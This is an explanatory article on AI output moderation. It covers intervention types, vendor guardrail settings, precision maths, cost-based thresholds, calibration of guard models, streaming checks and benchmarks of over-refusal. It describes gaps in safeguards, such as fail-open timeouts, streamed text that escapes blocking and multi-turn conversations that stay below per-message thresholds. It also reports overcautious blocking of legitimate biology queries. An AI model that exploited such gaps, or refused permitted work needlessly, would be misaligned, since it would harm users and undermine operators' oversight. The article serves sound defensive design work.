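# Choosing between blocking, flagging, redacting and warning in AI output moderation

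## How output moderation works and what each intervention does

Output moderation means checking text that an AI system has produced and acting on the result, before, while or after the user sees it. Operators, the companies that run chatbots, customer-service assistants and AI agents, use it to catch instructions for violence or crime, encouragement of self-harm, hateful or sexual material, leaked personal data and, in some businesses, medical or financial advice they do not want to give. Software does the checking because there is too much text for people to read. When the software detects a problem, the operator can withhold the answer, remove part of it, deliver it with a notice, or deliver it unchanged and ask a person to review it later.

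If the operator withholds a harmless answer, the user goes without help. A harmful answer that gets through has already reached the user by the time a reviewer opens it. The choice of intervention therefore depends on how often the check is wrong, whether it more often stops harmless answers or misses harmful ones, and how much of the damage can be repaired.

### From the model's text to an action

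A guardrail is software outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs and applies a preset action. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes a common arrangement in which the guardrail relays every prompt and response between the application and the model provider.

When the model answers a user's question, the guardrail passes the answer to a classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise particular kinds of harm. The classifier returns a score for each kind, typically between 0 and 1. In a sample result from OpenAI's *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for hate. The guardrail then compares each score with a threshold in the operator's policy, the score at which the action changes. In a sample from Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, where both thresholds are 0.1, sexual content scores 0.3 and counts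 as a violation, while self-harm scores 0.05 and passes. Finally, the guardrail takes the action the operator chose for that violation.

A violent frame from the war film may be acceptable on a film site and unacceptable in a children's app, even though its score is the same in both. OpenAI therefore advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A score of 0.86 doesn't mean an 86% chance of harm unless someone has calibrated the classifier by checking its scores against how often the content really was harmful.

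Some checks produce no score. Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building AI agents, describes three kinds of check in *Guardrails*: fixed rules, such as a pattern that matches US social security numbers; trained classifiers; and a language model that answers a plain question, such as whether a response prescribes medication.

Operators often run several checks at once, and the checks can disagree. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which proposes guardrails for groups of cooperating AI agents, applies the most restrictive verdict. It ranks blocking as the most restrictive, followed by asking for the user's approval, giving the agent corrective feedback, and letting the text through. A check can also fail to finish. The software described in DataRobot's *Moderations guardrails* waits ten seconds for each check and then, by default, lets the text through. Mistral AI offers a setting that blocks the text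 instead. In *Safety and guardrails*, Kore.ai calls these two behaviours fail-open and fail-closed, and recommends fail-closed for work where security or compliance matters. The setting is easy to overlook, and an operator who overlooks it may have a policy of blocking but still deliver text whenever a check times out.

A model can also decline a request itself, because its developers trained it to or the operator's instructions forbid the subject. To the user this may look exactly like a block, but the operator receives a different response. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when an outside classifier stops one of the company's Claude models, the response carries a machine-readable "refusal" marker, whereas the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. An operator who counts only the markers will therefore undercount the users who got no answer. Changing a guardrail's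 threshold also won't make the model refuse less often. OpenAI warns that a refusal may itself trigger a detection if it discusses the harmful subject, so a strict guardrail can block an appropriate refusal. From here on, "block" refers only to the guardrail's action.

### What each action does

Product menus use these words loosely, so the table gives each one a single meaning. "Log" and "hold for review" are variants of "flag". Logging records the output without sending it to a reviewer, and holding keeps the text back until the reviewer has decided.

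| Action | What the user sees | What the operator keeps | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block: withhold the whole output | A replacement message | The withheld text and its scores, if the operator stores them | Largely. The user can rephrase, or the operator can release the text, but the delay has already happened |
| Redact: remove or mask part and deliver the rest | The answer with a gap or a tag in it | The original and the edited version, if the operator stores both | Needless masking, yes, if the original survives. A detail the check missed, no |
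| Warn: deliver with a notice | The whole answer and the notice | The text, its scores and a record of the notice | A needless notice is easy to withdraw. Harmful text is already out |
| Flag: deliver unchanged and queue for a person | The answer, with no sign of a detection | The text and an item in a review queue | Not for that answer. A reviewer can only affect what happens next |
| Log: record the detection and ask nobody to review it | The same as for flag | A record | No, and possibly nobody ever learns of the mistake |
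| Hold for review: withhold until a person decides | A wait, then the answer or a replacement message | The text and the reviewer's decision | Yes, by releasing the answer, if the user still needs it |

For the interventions in the table, whether the text reaches the user matters more than how severe the intervention is. Block and hold keep the text from the user, so their typical mistake is withholding a harmless answer, which the operator can often still supply. Warn, flag and log let all of the text through, so their typical mistake is showing the user a harmful answer. Reviewing that answer an hour later can still be valuable, because the reviewer may be able to contact the user, suspend an account or prevent a repeat, but the user has already read it. Redaction withholds part of an answer and releases the rest, so it can make both mistakes in a single answer.

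How easily a user recovers from a mistaken block depends on what the operator offers next. In Anthropic's own apps, if a user has turned off automatic switching between models, the conversation pauses after a block, and the user can edit the message and retry or send it unchanged to a less capable model. With automatic switching on, the system sends the message to the less capable model itself. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an equivalent that developers can enable, in which a request that a classifier has declined goes to another model and the response names the model that answered. Switching models is a newer kind of action that fits none of the rows above. The user gets an answer, though perhaps a weaker one. Kore.ai's "reask" action is similar. The guardrail rejects the output and prompts the same model again with added guidance, up to two times by default, before blocking.

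The third column also involves a decision about what to store. Operators need the withheld text to establish that a block was mistaken, and they need records of more than the detections to find harmful answers that slipped through. Cloudflare's product logs every request, including those that pass all checks, according to Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails*. DataRobot records the response, each check's score and duration, the resulting action and any replacement text. Such records help operators correct a policy, but they also store users' conversations, including the worst ones.

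### What products call these actions

Real products offer only some of the six actions, often under other names. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, offers block, mask and detect. Masking replaces a detail with a tag such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it works only with the filters for sensitive information, so an operator can mask a phone number but not a violent paragraph in an otherwise useful answer. For violence, the operator can only block or detect. "Detect" leaves the text unchanged and returns the finding in a technical trace, so it is a form of logging. AWS presents it mainly as a way to try out a guardrail.

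DataRobot's three actions are block, report and replace. "Report" records the score and lets the text through, as if the operator had set no intervention. "Replace" swaps in a cleaned version, but only where the checking model supplies one. Both companies' limits on redaction probably have the same practical cause. A score for a whole answer indicates that something in it is wrong, but the software needs to know which words to remove. Those words are easy to find when the problem is an email address, and much harder to find when it is a dangerous idea spread over three paragraphs.

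Kore.ai offers the most actions, with seven: block, warn, redact, escalate, fix, reask and filter. Operators can assign different actions to different levels of severity. In the example in *Guardrails*, a low-severity detection leads to "warn", a medium one to "reask" and a high one to "block". "Warn" lets the text through and logs a message without warning the user, although Kore.ai's overview, *Safety and guardrails*, lists warning users among the things guardrails can do. "Escalate" holds the content until a person decides whether to release it.

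UiPath, an automation company, uses "escalate" in much the same way for the tools that an agent calls, such as a database search. Its *Custom guardrails* offers log, filter, block and escalate, and warns that filtering out critical information may lower the quality of the agent's work and that blocking a tool can make the agent fail. With UiPath's *Agent Tool Guardrail Escalation App*, a reviewer can inspect a tool's input before the call, or its output before the agent receives it.

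Other providers offer fewer options. Microsoft offers "annotate" and "annotate and block" for models, but only "annotate and block" for agents. Its "Low" severity setting is the strictest because it catches content of low severity and everything worse, yet Microsoft's table labels it the least restrictive. Google Cloud's Model Armor either inspects only, or inspects and blocks. In Google's separate tool for building agents, the operator can replace a stopped reply with a fixed message, a newly generated response or a handoff to another agent (Google Cloud, *Guardrails*). Mistral AI's built-in guardrails can only block, and they check only the user's input, so a customer who wants to moderate outputs has to call the classifier separately and write the code that acts on its results.

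"Flag" is the term most likely to mislead, because flagged content may never be reviewed by a person. Cloudflare's customers can choose to flag, ignore or block each category of harm, and the company's documentation says flagged content is logged for review. In practice, the detection appears in a dashboard and the text is still delivered. *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* notes that a flagged prompt still passes to the model. Customers have to arrange any human review themselves. In OpenAI's moderation service, "flagged" is a true-or-false field in the result. The model generates its answer as usual, and nothing happens unless the developer's code reads the field and acts on it. A company that says it flags harmful outputs might have someone review them within minutes or might only record the result in a file, so it is worth asking who reviews flagged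 items and how soon.

A "block" setting can end up only logging a response when the answer is streamed. Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the words as the model produces them. On one of its interfaces, Cloudflare checks a streamed response and records the result but does not enforce it, so the user receives the full text whatever setting the operator chose. OpenAI's scores for a streamed answer also arrive only once the answer is complete.

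None of these menus includes a setting that shows the user the answer with a notice attached. An operator who wants to warn, in the sense used here, has to build the notice into its own application.

### One day of detections

A hypothetical service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 0.1% (the base rate) are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly classifies 1% of the harmless ones as harmful.

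| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not detected | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 harmless outputs that the classifier detects are false positives, and the 50 harmful ones it misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 950 out of 10,940, or about 8.7%. More than nine detections in ten are wrong, even though the classifier correctly classifies 99% of harmless outputs and 95% of harmful ones.

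This surprises people, and the reason is the base rate. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless side produces more detections than a high success rate on the harmful side. Writing *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of harmful outputs caught and *f* for the share of harmless outputs wrongly detected:

precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

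If only *b* changed, the same classifier's precision would be 49% when 1% of outputs were harmful and about 99% on a test set that was half harmful. A vendor's precision figure from such a test set may be accurately reported and still be a very poor guide to precision on a service where harm is rare. By the same formula, catching every harmful output would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false detections would raise it to 16%.

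The invented 1% false positive rate is plausible for a good system on ordinary material. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) introduces a detector that raised false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts, averaged over seven test sets. These figures are for prompts, not outputs, and the rate varied widely between sets. There were no false alarms on the code and school-mathematics sets, but between about 3% and 6% on a set of general instructions. At a 5% rate, the invented service would have 49,950 false positives a day and a precision below 2%.

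The 95% is generous. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that ten earlier guard models missed, on average, between 21% and 58% of harmful model responses across five public test sets. Llama Guard 3, the model behind Cloudflare's product when Liao described it, missed 43%. In *Safety-Flag* (2026) the same model missed 34.5% of harmful items, and at that rate the invented service would catch 655 harmful outputs a day and let 345 through. Some misses are easy to understand, such as when a general-purpose model used as a moderator in *Safety-Flag* passed the statement that "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or swear word.

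A single catch rate is a simplification because a moderation model can perform better on some categories of harm than on others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the company's moderation model's scores by category on a measure that combines precision with the share of harm caught, where 1 is perfect. The model scores 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, so an action that makes sense for the first category may be a poor choice for the second.

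If the operator blocks all 10,940 detected answers, it stops 950 harmful ones and withholds 9,990 harmless ones. If it flags them instead, users receive all of them, and reviewers, if they have time, open more than ten harmless answers for each harmful one. In both cases, users also receive the 50 harmful answers that detection missed.

Some operators knowingly accept false positives. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and rerouted them to a less capable model, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that the alternative was delaying the release by weeks or months. The company expected to frustrate legitimate users, including people who only wanted help reading their lab results. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that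 biology-related rerouting then fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

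## Setting the thresholds between interventions

Anthropic's broad block on biology queries reflected a judgment that misuse is worse than leaving questions unanswered. Every moderation policy rests on a comparison like this, though operators seldom state it. An operator who assigns numbers to these harms can use simple algebra to find where to switch from warning to redacting, and from redacting to blocking.

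### Expected cost

Suppose a classifier puts the probability that an output is harmful at *p*, and the operator can trust that number. Each possible action has one cost if the output really is harmful and another if it is harmless. The expected cost weights the two by their probabilities:

expected cost = *p* × (cost if harmful) + (1 − *p*) × (cost if harmless)

The operator works this out for every action and chooses the one with the lowest cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for classifiers whose mistakes differ in seriousness. Costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. The action with the lowest cost may be one that treats the less likely possibility as true. In Elkan's example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed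 customer. For the same reason, an operator can be right to withhold an answer that is probably harmless.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to decide. The system should decline whenever its best guess has a higher expected loss than declining. If a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.1, the system should guess only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), explains that declining often means passing the case to a human expert. An operator moderating outputs has more options, but can compare their expected losses in the same way.

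### A worked example

The penalties below are invented. Showing a needless warning counts as one point, and delivering a harmful answer with no intervention ("allow") counts as 100.

| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 0 | 100*p* | below 3.2% |
| Warn | 70 | 1 | 1 + 69*p* | 3.2% to 9.1% |
| Redact | 20 | 6 | 6 + 14*p* | 9.1% to 33.3% |
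| Block | 2 | 15 | 15 − 13*p* | above 33.3% |

To find where one action overtakes another, set their expected costs equal. Allowing and warning cost the same when 100*p* = 1 + 69*p*, which gives *p* = 1/31, or about 3.2%. There is a shortcut for moving from a milder action to a stricter one:

switching point = extra cost on harmless outputs / (extra cost on harmless outputs + saving on harmful ones)

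Redacting instead of warning adds 5 points on a harmless output and removes 50 on a harmful one, so the switch comes when the probability of harm reaches 5/55, or 9.1%. Blocking instead of redacting adds 9 points on a harmless output and removes 18 on a harmful one, so that switch comes at 9/27, or 33.3%.

These thresholds are lower than many people would expect. Blocking is the best choice here even for an answer that is twice as likely to be harmless as harmful. An operator who could only allow or block, with no actions in between, would have to start blocking at 13.3%. Customers of a product that can't redact violent text, for instance, have to withhold answers they could otherwise have delivered in part.

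In the invented service of the previous section, only 8.7% of detections were correct. If the operator knows only that the classifier detected an output, then *p* is 8.7%, and warning has the lowest expected loss at 7.0 points, compared with 7.2 for redacting, 8.7 for allowing and 13.9 for blocking. With these values, blocking every detection would be worse than having no moderation. Blocking becomes worthwhile only if the scores can separate a smaller group of outputs that are much more likely to be harmful.

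Small mistakes near a switching point do little harm. At *p* = 30%, redacting has an expected loss of 10.2 points and blocking 11.1, so an operator who blocks slightly too early loses less than one extra point. At 80% the figures are 17.2 and 4.6, so the choice matters much more. Rough estimates of loss are therefore good enough for most decisions, provided that the operator measures them all from the same baseline. Elkan found that the costs supplied with a well-known credit dataset broke this rule. In moderation, the likely mistake is to add 15 points to the loss from blocking a useful answer and also subtract 15 points from the loss from allowing it. This counts the same answer twice and raises the threshold at which blocking beats allowing from 13.3% to 23.4%.

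### Adding a review queue

The value of a flag depends entirely on what a reviewer does afterwards. Suppose that we deduct 0.5 points for handling each flagged output, and that a reviewer who opens a harmful one in time can prevent half the harm. A late review takes as long as a timely one, so the deduction is the same.

| Flagging with a review rate of | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Cheapest when *p* is |
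|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.5 | 0.5 | 1.1% to 13.4% |
| 5% | 98 | 0.5 | never |

At a 90% review rate, flagging averts an average of 45 points of harm, which leaves 55 plus the handling cost. Flagging then has a lower loss than warning whether the output is harmful or harmless, so it is the better choice at every *p*. Elkan calls this dominance, and an operator can rule out a dominated action without knowing any probabilities. Flagging also replaces redaction as the action with the lowest expected loss in the lower part of redaction's former range.

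At a 5% review rate, the same queue averts 2.5 points of harm on average. Flagging beats allowing only when *p* is above 20%, and at 20% the expected loss is 8.8 points for redaction and 20 for flagging. Because flagging helps only through the review that follows, the review rate has to pass 31% before flagging has the lowest expected loss for even some outputs, and 61% before it beats warning at every value of *p*. Whether an operator can reach such rates depends on the size of the queue and the number of reviewers.

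Flagging items but reviewing only 5% of them is, in practice, logging with occasional spot checks. If unopened items cost nothing to handle, this becomes the cheapest action between the thresholds of 1% and 3.4%, but it always saves less than 2% of the expected cost.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition that accounts for this when software reads figures from documents. Review is worthwhile only if the chance that the software is wrong exceeds the reviewer's error rate plus the ratio of the review cost to the cost of an error. If reviewers are inaccurate or slow enough, no reading is worth sending to them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) calculates the corresponding break-even price, which is the most an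 organisation should pay for each review. In the example here, with a 90% review rate, that price is about 2.3 points, more than four times the assumed handling cost.

### When a score is not a probability

Switching points are probabilities, but the scores from most guard models (language models used as safety classifiers) are not. Researchers usually measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy as expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right, and average the differences. If the model is 95% confident in a group of predictions but only 80% of them are right, the difference for that group is 15 percentage points.

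*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured nine open guard models on twelve test sets. When the guards judged model responses, the best had an average error of 11.4 points and the worst 28.0. Several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Even the best guard's error is larger than the distance from "allow" to "redact" in the worked example. The study excluded commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

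Newer guards do somewhat better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 8.75 points for its own guard and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was the best of all the models tested at ranking harmful text above harmless text, so a model can put outputs in nearly the right order and still assign them the wrong probabilities.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes an extreme case, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were zero or one, so almost no output falls in the range for warning or redacting, and a policy with four actions in effect has only two, allow and block. The operator can't tune the guard either. When Na limited it to stopping 1% of harmless material, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful material. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) similarly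 reports that reasoning improved overall accuracy but could reduce the share of harm caught under strict limits on false positives.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen on labelled examples, before converting them to probabilities. It cut the error of Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without reasoning, from 4.3 points to 1.5. It helped much less in Liu and colleagues' tests. Eight of their nine guards improved on responses, by between 0.5 and 3.3 points, and the ninth, which was the best calibrated, got worse. They had chosen the constant on one test set and applied it to the others, much as an operator does when relying on someone else's calibration.

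Calibration also depends on which model wrote the text the guard is scoring. On answers to jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5 points when Llama 2 wrote the answers and 49.4 points when Solar, another model, wrote them. An operator who changes the chatbot may therefore need new thresholds even if the guard stays the same. Updates to the guard can also matter. Mistral AI sets its default thresholds by performance on an internal test set, and warns customers that policies built on its scores may need recalibrating when it updates the moderation model.

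The score thresholds also depend on the base rate of harm. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when harm is rarer in use than in the calibration data, assuming that harmful texts look the same in both settings and so do harmless ones. Take a score of 0.9 that is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful. On a service where 0.1% of outputs are harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.9%, and the right action in the worked example is to allow the output. Warning would begin at a score of about 0.971, redacting at 0.990 and blocking at 0.998. All three thresholds fall within the top 3% of the scale, where overconfident guards put most of their verdicts.

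For classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. An operator can sample its own outputs from each band of scores, have people label them, and start warning at the score where about 3.2% are harmful. The scikit-learn software library has a tool that tunes a threshold against a stated table of costs. Labelling is the expensive part, and 300 labels from a band would include about ten harmful outputs, enough to estimate the harmful share only to within about two percentage points.

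This method relies on the ranking, which seems to stay more reliable than the probabilities when the data changes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar data, even the best model's estimates were off by about 20 points, but the models still ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones well. Thresholds transfer poorly to new data. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that looked accurate without special training for calibration, but only because it decided just a small set of easy cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For moderation, that supports tuning the thresholds separately for each category of harm.

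No threshold will reliably catch text unlike anything in the guard's training data, because the guard may score such text confidently. Hendrickx and colleagues treat unfamiliar input as a separate reason for a model to decline to decide. An operator launching in a new language should expect this problem and send a sample of text to reviewers regardless of score.

### Harms that do not fit the formula

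If the penalty for allowing a harmful output is 1,000,000 points instead of 100, and the penalty for blocking stays the same, blocking beats allowing whenever *p* is above 0.0015%, or about 1 in 67,000. Nobody can check whether a classifier's 1 in 67,000 is really 1 in 670,000, because any sample of practical size would probably contain no harmful outputs. For rare catastrophes, the choice of action therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The formula also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster as equal to a certain loss of 100 points, though many people would accept a much larger certain loss to avoid that risk.

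*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes long conversations in which every message stays below the threshold while the exchange as a whole becomes unsafe. It proposes scoring the whole session by tracking how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive information has built up and how the model's tendency to comply has changed. The formula fails when answers do harm only in combination, as when four harmless replies together make up a dangerous procedure. If each answer instead carried its own separate 1% risk, the expected harms would add up, and the best action for each answer would stay the same.

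It is less clear how often this matters. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored mental-health conversations both as wholes and one exchange at a time, and the average of the exchange scores closely tracked the whole-conversation score. This is some reassurance for operators who can check only single answers. But the exchange scores didn't reflect how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones, and an average can look mild even when one exchange is very bad.

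The formula also doesn't specify whose costs to count. A user who asks for a message to frighten a former partner may be pleased with the result, but the recipient will never appear in the operator's satisfaction data. Such people are easy to leave out, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) shows. To decide when a moderation model should pass a case to a person, the paper prices review by the reviewers' time and hourly pay, and errors by the revenue a business loses when customers leave. Review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. Taken at face value, and with perfect reviewers, that ratio justifies review only when the model is at least 64% likely to be wrong. It may be a fair estimate of what errors cost the business, but it gives no weight to harm to people who aren't customers.

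### The case for fixed rules

For the worst categories, such as sexual material involving children or instructions for making nerve agents, an operator may reasonably prefer to always block rather than calculate a threshold. The probabilities can't be measured, and estimates of the harm from mistakes are close to guesswork. A fixed rule is easy to explain, treats every user alike, and prevents staff under commercial pressure from adjusting the estimates to get the answer they want. In some categories, the law already determines the choice.

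Legal scholars have had the same argument about social media. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, defends weighing the competing interests in each context, and acknowledges critics' complaint that this makes decisions less predictable and less uniform. Douek replies that people who write categorical rules also balance interests when they decide what a category covers, but do so less openly. Categories also encourage a choice between taking a post down and leaving it up, which makes labeling it or reducing its circulation look like a lack of conviction.

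An operator who blocks every output scoring above a threshold *t* and allows the rest is acting as if a missed harmful output were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one. Mistral AI's sample settings for inputs use thresholds of 0.1 for sexual content and 0.3 for jailbreaking, which would imply ratios of 9 and about 2.3 if the scores were calibrated. A rule with no visible threshold also implies a ratio. Blocking every detection in the invented service withholds about 10.5 harmless answers for each harmful one, which makes sense only if a harmful answer is at least 10.5 times as bad as a needless block.

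The same holds for operators who set targets instead of assigning a loss to each outcome. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, studied three ways of telling a classifier when to decline: assign a loss to declining, cap the average loss on the cases it decides, or require it to decide a minimum share of cases. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, in which the classifier declines once the expected loss passes a threshold. A target of at most one harmful answer in 10,000 therefore also implies a loss for declining. Even a target of "never" implies a finite loss for harm if the operator delivers anything, because every output has some chance of being harmful.

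This reply helps to show where fixed rules are appropriate, but it doesn't rule them out. A ratio of 10.5 is so low for nerve-agent instructions that it needs no debate, and a fixed rule saves time. The same ratio is very high for mild profanity, and an operator who blocks every detection of it probably hasn't calculated the ratio.

### Disagreement about the costs

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure how strongly people object to different moderation decisions. They surveyed 160 people about a fictional social media platform's decisions on 40 posts, and half of the participants rated their approval or disapproval on an open-ended scale. Missed hate speech scored −28.1, wrongly treating a harmless post as hateful −16.7, and passing the decision to a human moderator −4.8. The paper's discussion concludes that users mind wrongful moderation more,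 which is the opposite of what its figures show. Participants agreed closely about missed hate speech, but agreed less than chance would predict about passing the decision to a moderator.

If only errors count, these numbers support removing a post once it is more than 37% likely to be hateful. But the participants also valued correct decisions, especially leaving harmless posts alone, and counting those raises the threshold to 53%. Counting correct decisions had an even larger effect on human review. It made accepting every decision the best policy for nearly all the classifiers the researchers tried. When only errors counted, the best policy sent between 20% and 32% of decisions to human reviewers on familiar data, and at least 98% on unfamiliar data.

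People are unlikely to agree on exact costs, so it helps to know which disagreements would change the thresholds. A sensitivity check tests this by varying one cost, holding the others fixed and recalculating the thresholds. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) does a similar check on staffing, and estimates that catching 80% of hate speech in eight languages would cost between 2.8% and 16.6% of revenue, depending on whether one or three people review each post and how fast they work.

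The penalty assigned to blocking a harmless answer is a good value to vary first, because users and safety staff are likely to disagree about it. The worked example set it at 15. The table halves and doubles that figure and leaves out flagging.

| Cost of blocking a harmless answer | Redact when *p* is | Block when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | never | above 8.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% to 18.2% | above 18.2% |
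| 15 | 9.1% to 33.3% | above 33.3% |
| 30 | 9.1% to 57.1% | above 57.1% |

Warning begins at 3.2% at all of these costs, so people who disagree about the cost of blocking can still agree on that threshold. If the cost is below 7.8, redaction is not used at any probability. The operator's next step is to count the outputs with probabilities between 8.7% and 57.1%, since only their treatment depends on whose estimate of the cost is right. The disagreement can wait if there are a few dozen a day, but if there are thousands, it is worth paying to find out how much a needless block harms the people who encounter it.

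## Blocking: forms, timing and the cost of withholding harmless answers

The harm done by a needless block depends partly on when it happens. A guardrail can check a whole answer before the user sees any of it, or check the answer in pieces while the model is still writing. An application can also remove text the user has already started to read. Vendors call all three methods filtering, but the methods differ in how much harmful text reaches the user.

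### When the check runs

The simplest arrangement is to check the whole answer before showing any of it, so the user gets either the full text or a replacement message. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a call that doesn't stream normally returns no text if the filter detects a violation, although a long response occasionally comes back in part. The drawback is that if the model takes 20 seconds to write an answer, the user looks at an empty screen for 20 seconds plus the time the check takes.

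Buffering shortens the wait because the guardrail collects, checks and releases the answer one piece at a time. Microsoft's *Content streaming* and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* both describe this as the default. The text then arrives in bursts, which some developers dislike. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on users' advice to switch the filter to its asynchronous mode.

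In asynchronous mode, the application displays words as the model produces them, while the filter works in the background. This adds no delay, but users can see offending text before the filter detects it. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text (roughly 170 English words). In its sample, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the finding that stops the stream covers about 990 characters. AWS also sends each piece immediately and blocks only what follows a detection. It can't redact personal details in this mode.

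Stopping a streamed answer partway leaves the earlier text on the screen, and Microsoft tells developers to write their own code to remove it. By then the user may have read or copied the text, or software receiving it may have acted on it. Retracting a harmful answer is therefore closer to flagging it than to blocking it. If the answer was harmless, retraction is probably the most irritating kind of mistake, because the user watches a useful answer disappear.

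| Form | Delay | What the user has already read | What the classifier lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer | The full writing time plus the check | Nothing | Nothing from the answer, but perhaps the question |
| Buffer and check in pieces | The time to fill and check each piece | Earlier pieces, which passed | Everything the model has yet to write |
| Stop an unbuffered stream | None | Possibly the harmful text and up to about 1,000 characters more | Everything the model has yet to write |
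| Stop and retract | None | The same, until the application removes it | Everything the model has yet to write |

### Judging an unfinished answer

Operators who buffer must choose how much text to check at a time. For agents on Amazon's service, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, about eight words. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway that passes model responses to Amazon's guardrails, smaller buffers let the software reject a response sooner but require more calls to the guardrail.

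More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. An answer of 2,000 characters, checked every 50, goes through 40 checks, and one detection is enough to stop it. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, the chance of needlessly stopping the answer would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. Checks on the same answer aren't independent, so the real figure should be lower. Still, an operator can't assume that an error rate measured on complete answers will hold for streamed ones.

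Training a classifier to score answers as they stream is also difficult. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers that open with the same harmless passage, after which one turns harmful. Because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, ordinary training pushes the classifier towards a 50% score on the shared opening. The paper's method gives most weight to the passages where the classifier is most confident of harm, so the classifier can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens (words or fragments of words) during training, so that one odd word doesn't cause a whole answer to be classed as harmful. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) addresses the same problem with finer labels. Its training set has 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses with labels on individual tokens, and the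 training also takes into account how each complete response turned out.

A classifier may not see the question or the end of the answer. "Add the second one ten minutes later" could be about vegetables or explosives. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on prompts and answers with a single check of each answer alongside its prompt. People paid to break the system then found serious failures about half as often, and the system refused 0.038% of live traffic, compared with 0.073% under the earlier design. The new check used 50% more computation.

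They solved that problem by running two checks in sequence. In the final system, a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, so it blocks fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges sent to the second check. Other operators with a fast but imprecise classifier could also use its detections to trigger a better check instead of withholding the answer.

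### Benchmarks and real traffic

Researchers commonly measure over-blocking by giving a system harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and calculating the share it refuses. Two well-known sets of such prompts are XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025). A low score can mislead if the system hardly ever refuses anything.

*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology research prompts, first gives them 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, as a control. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, but seven refused only between 9% and 73% of the time. A model in the second group may look tolerant of legitimate research only because it refuses less often in general. In the control test, every refusal by an Anthropic model came from a filter outside the model, so a benchmark of models can partly measure their external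 filters.

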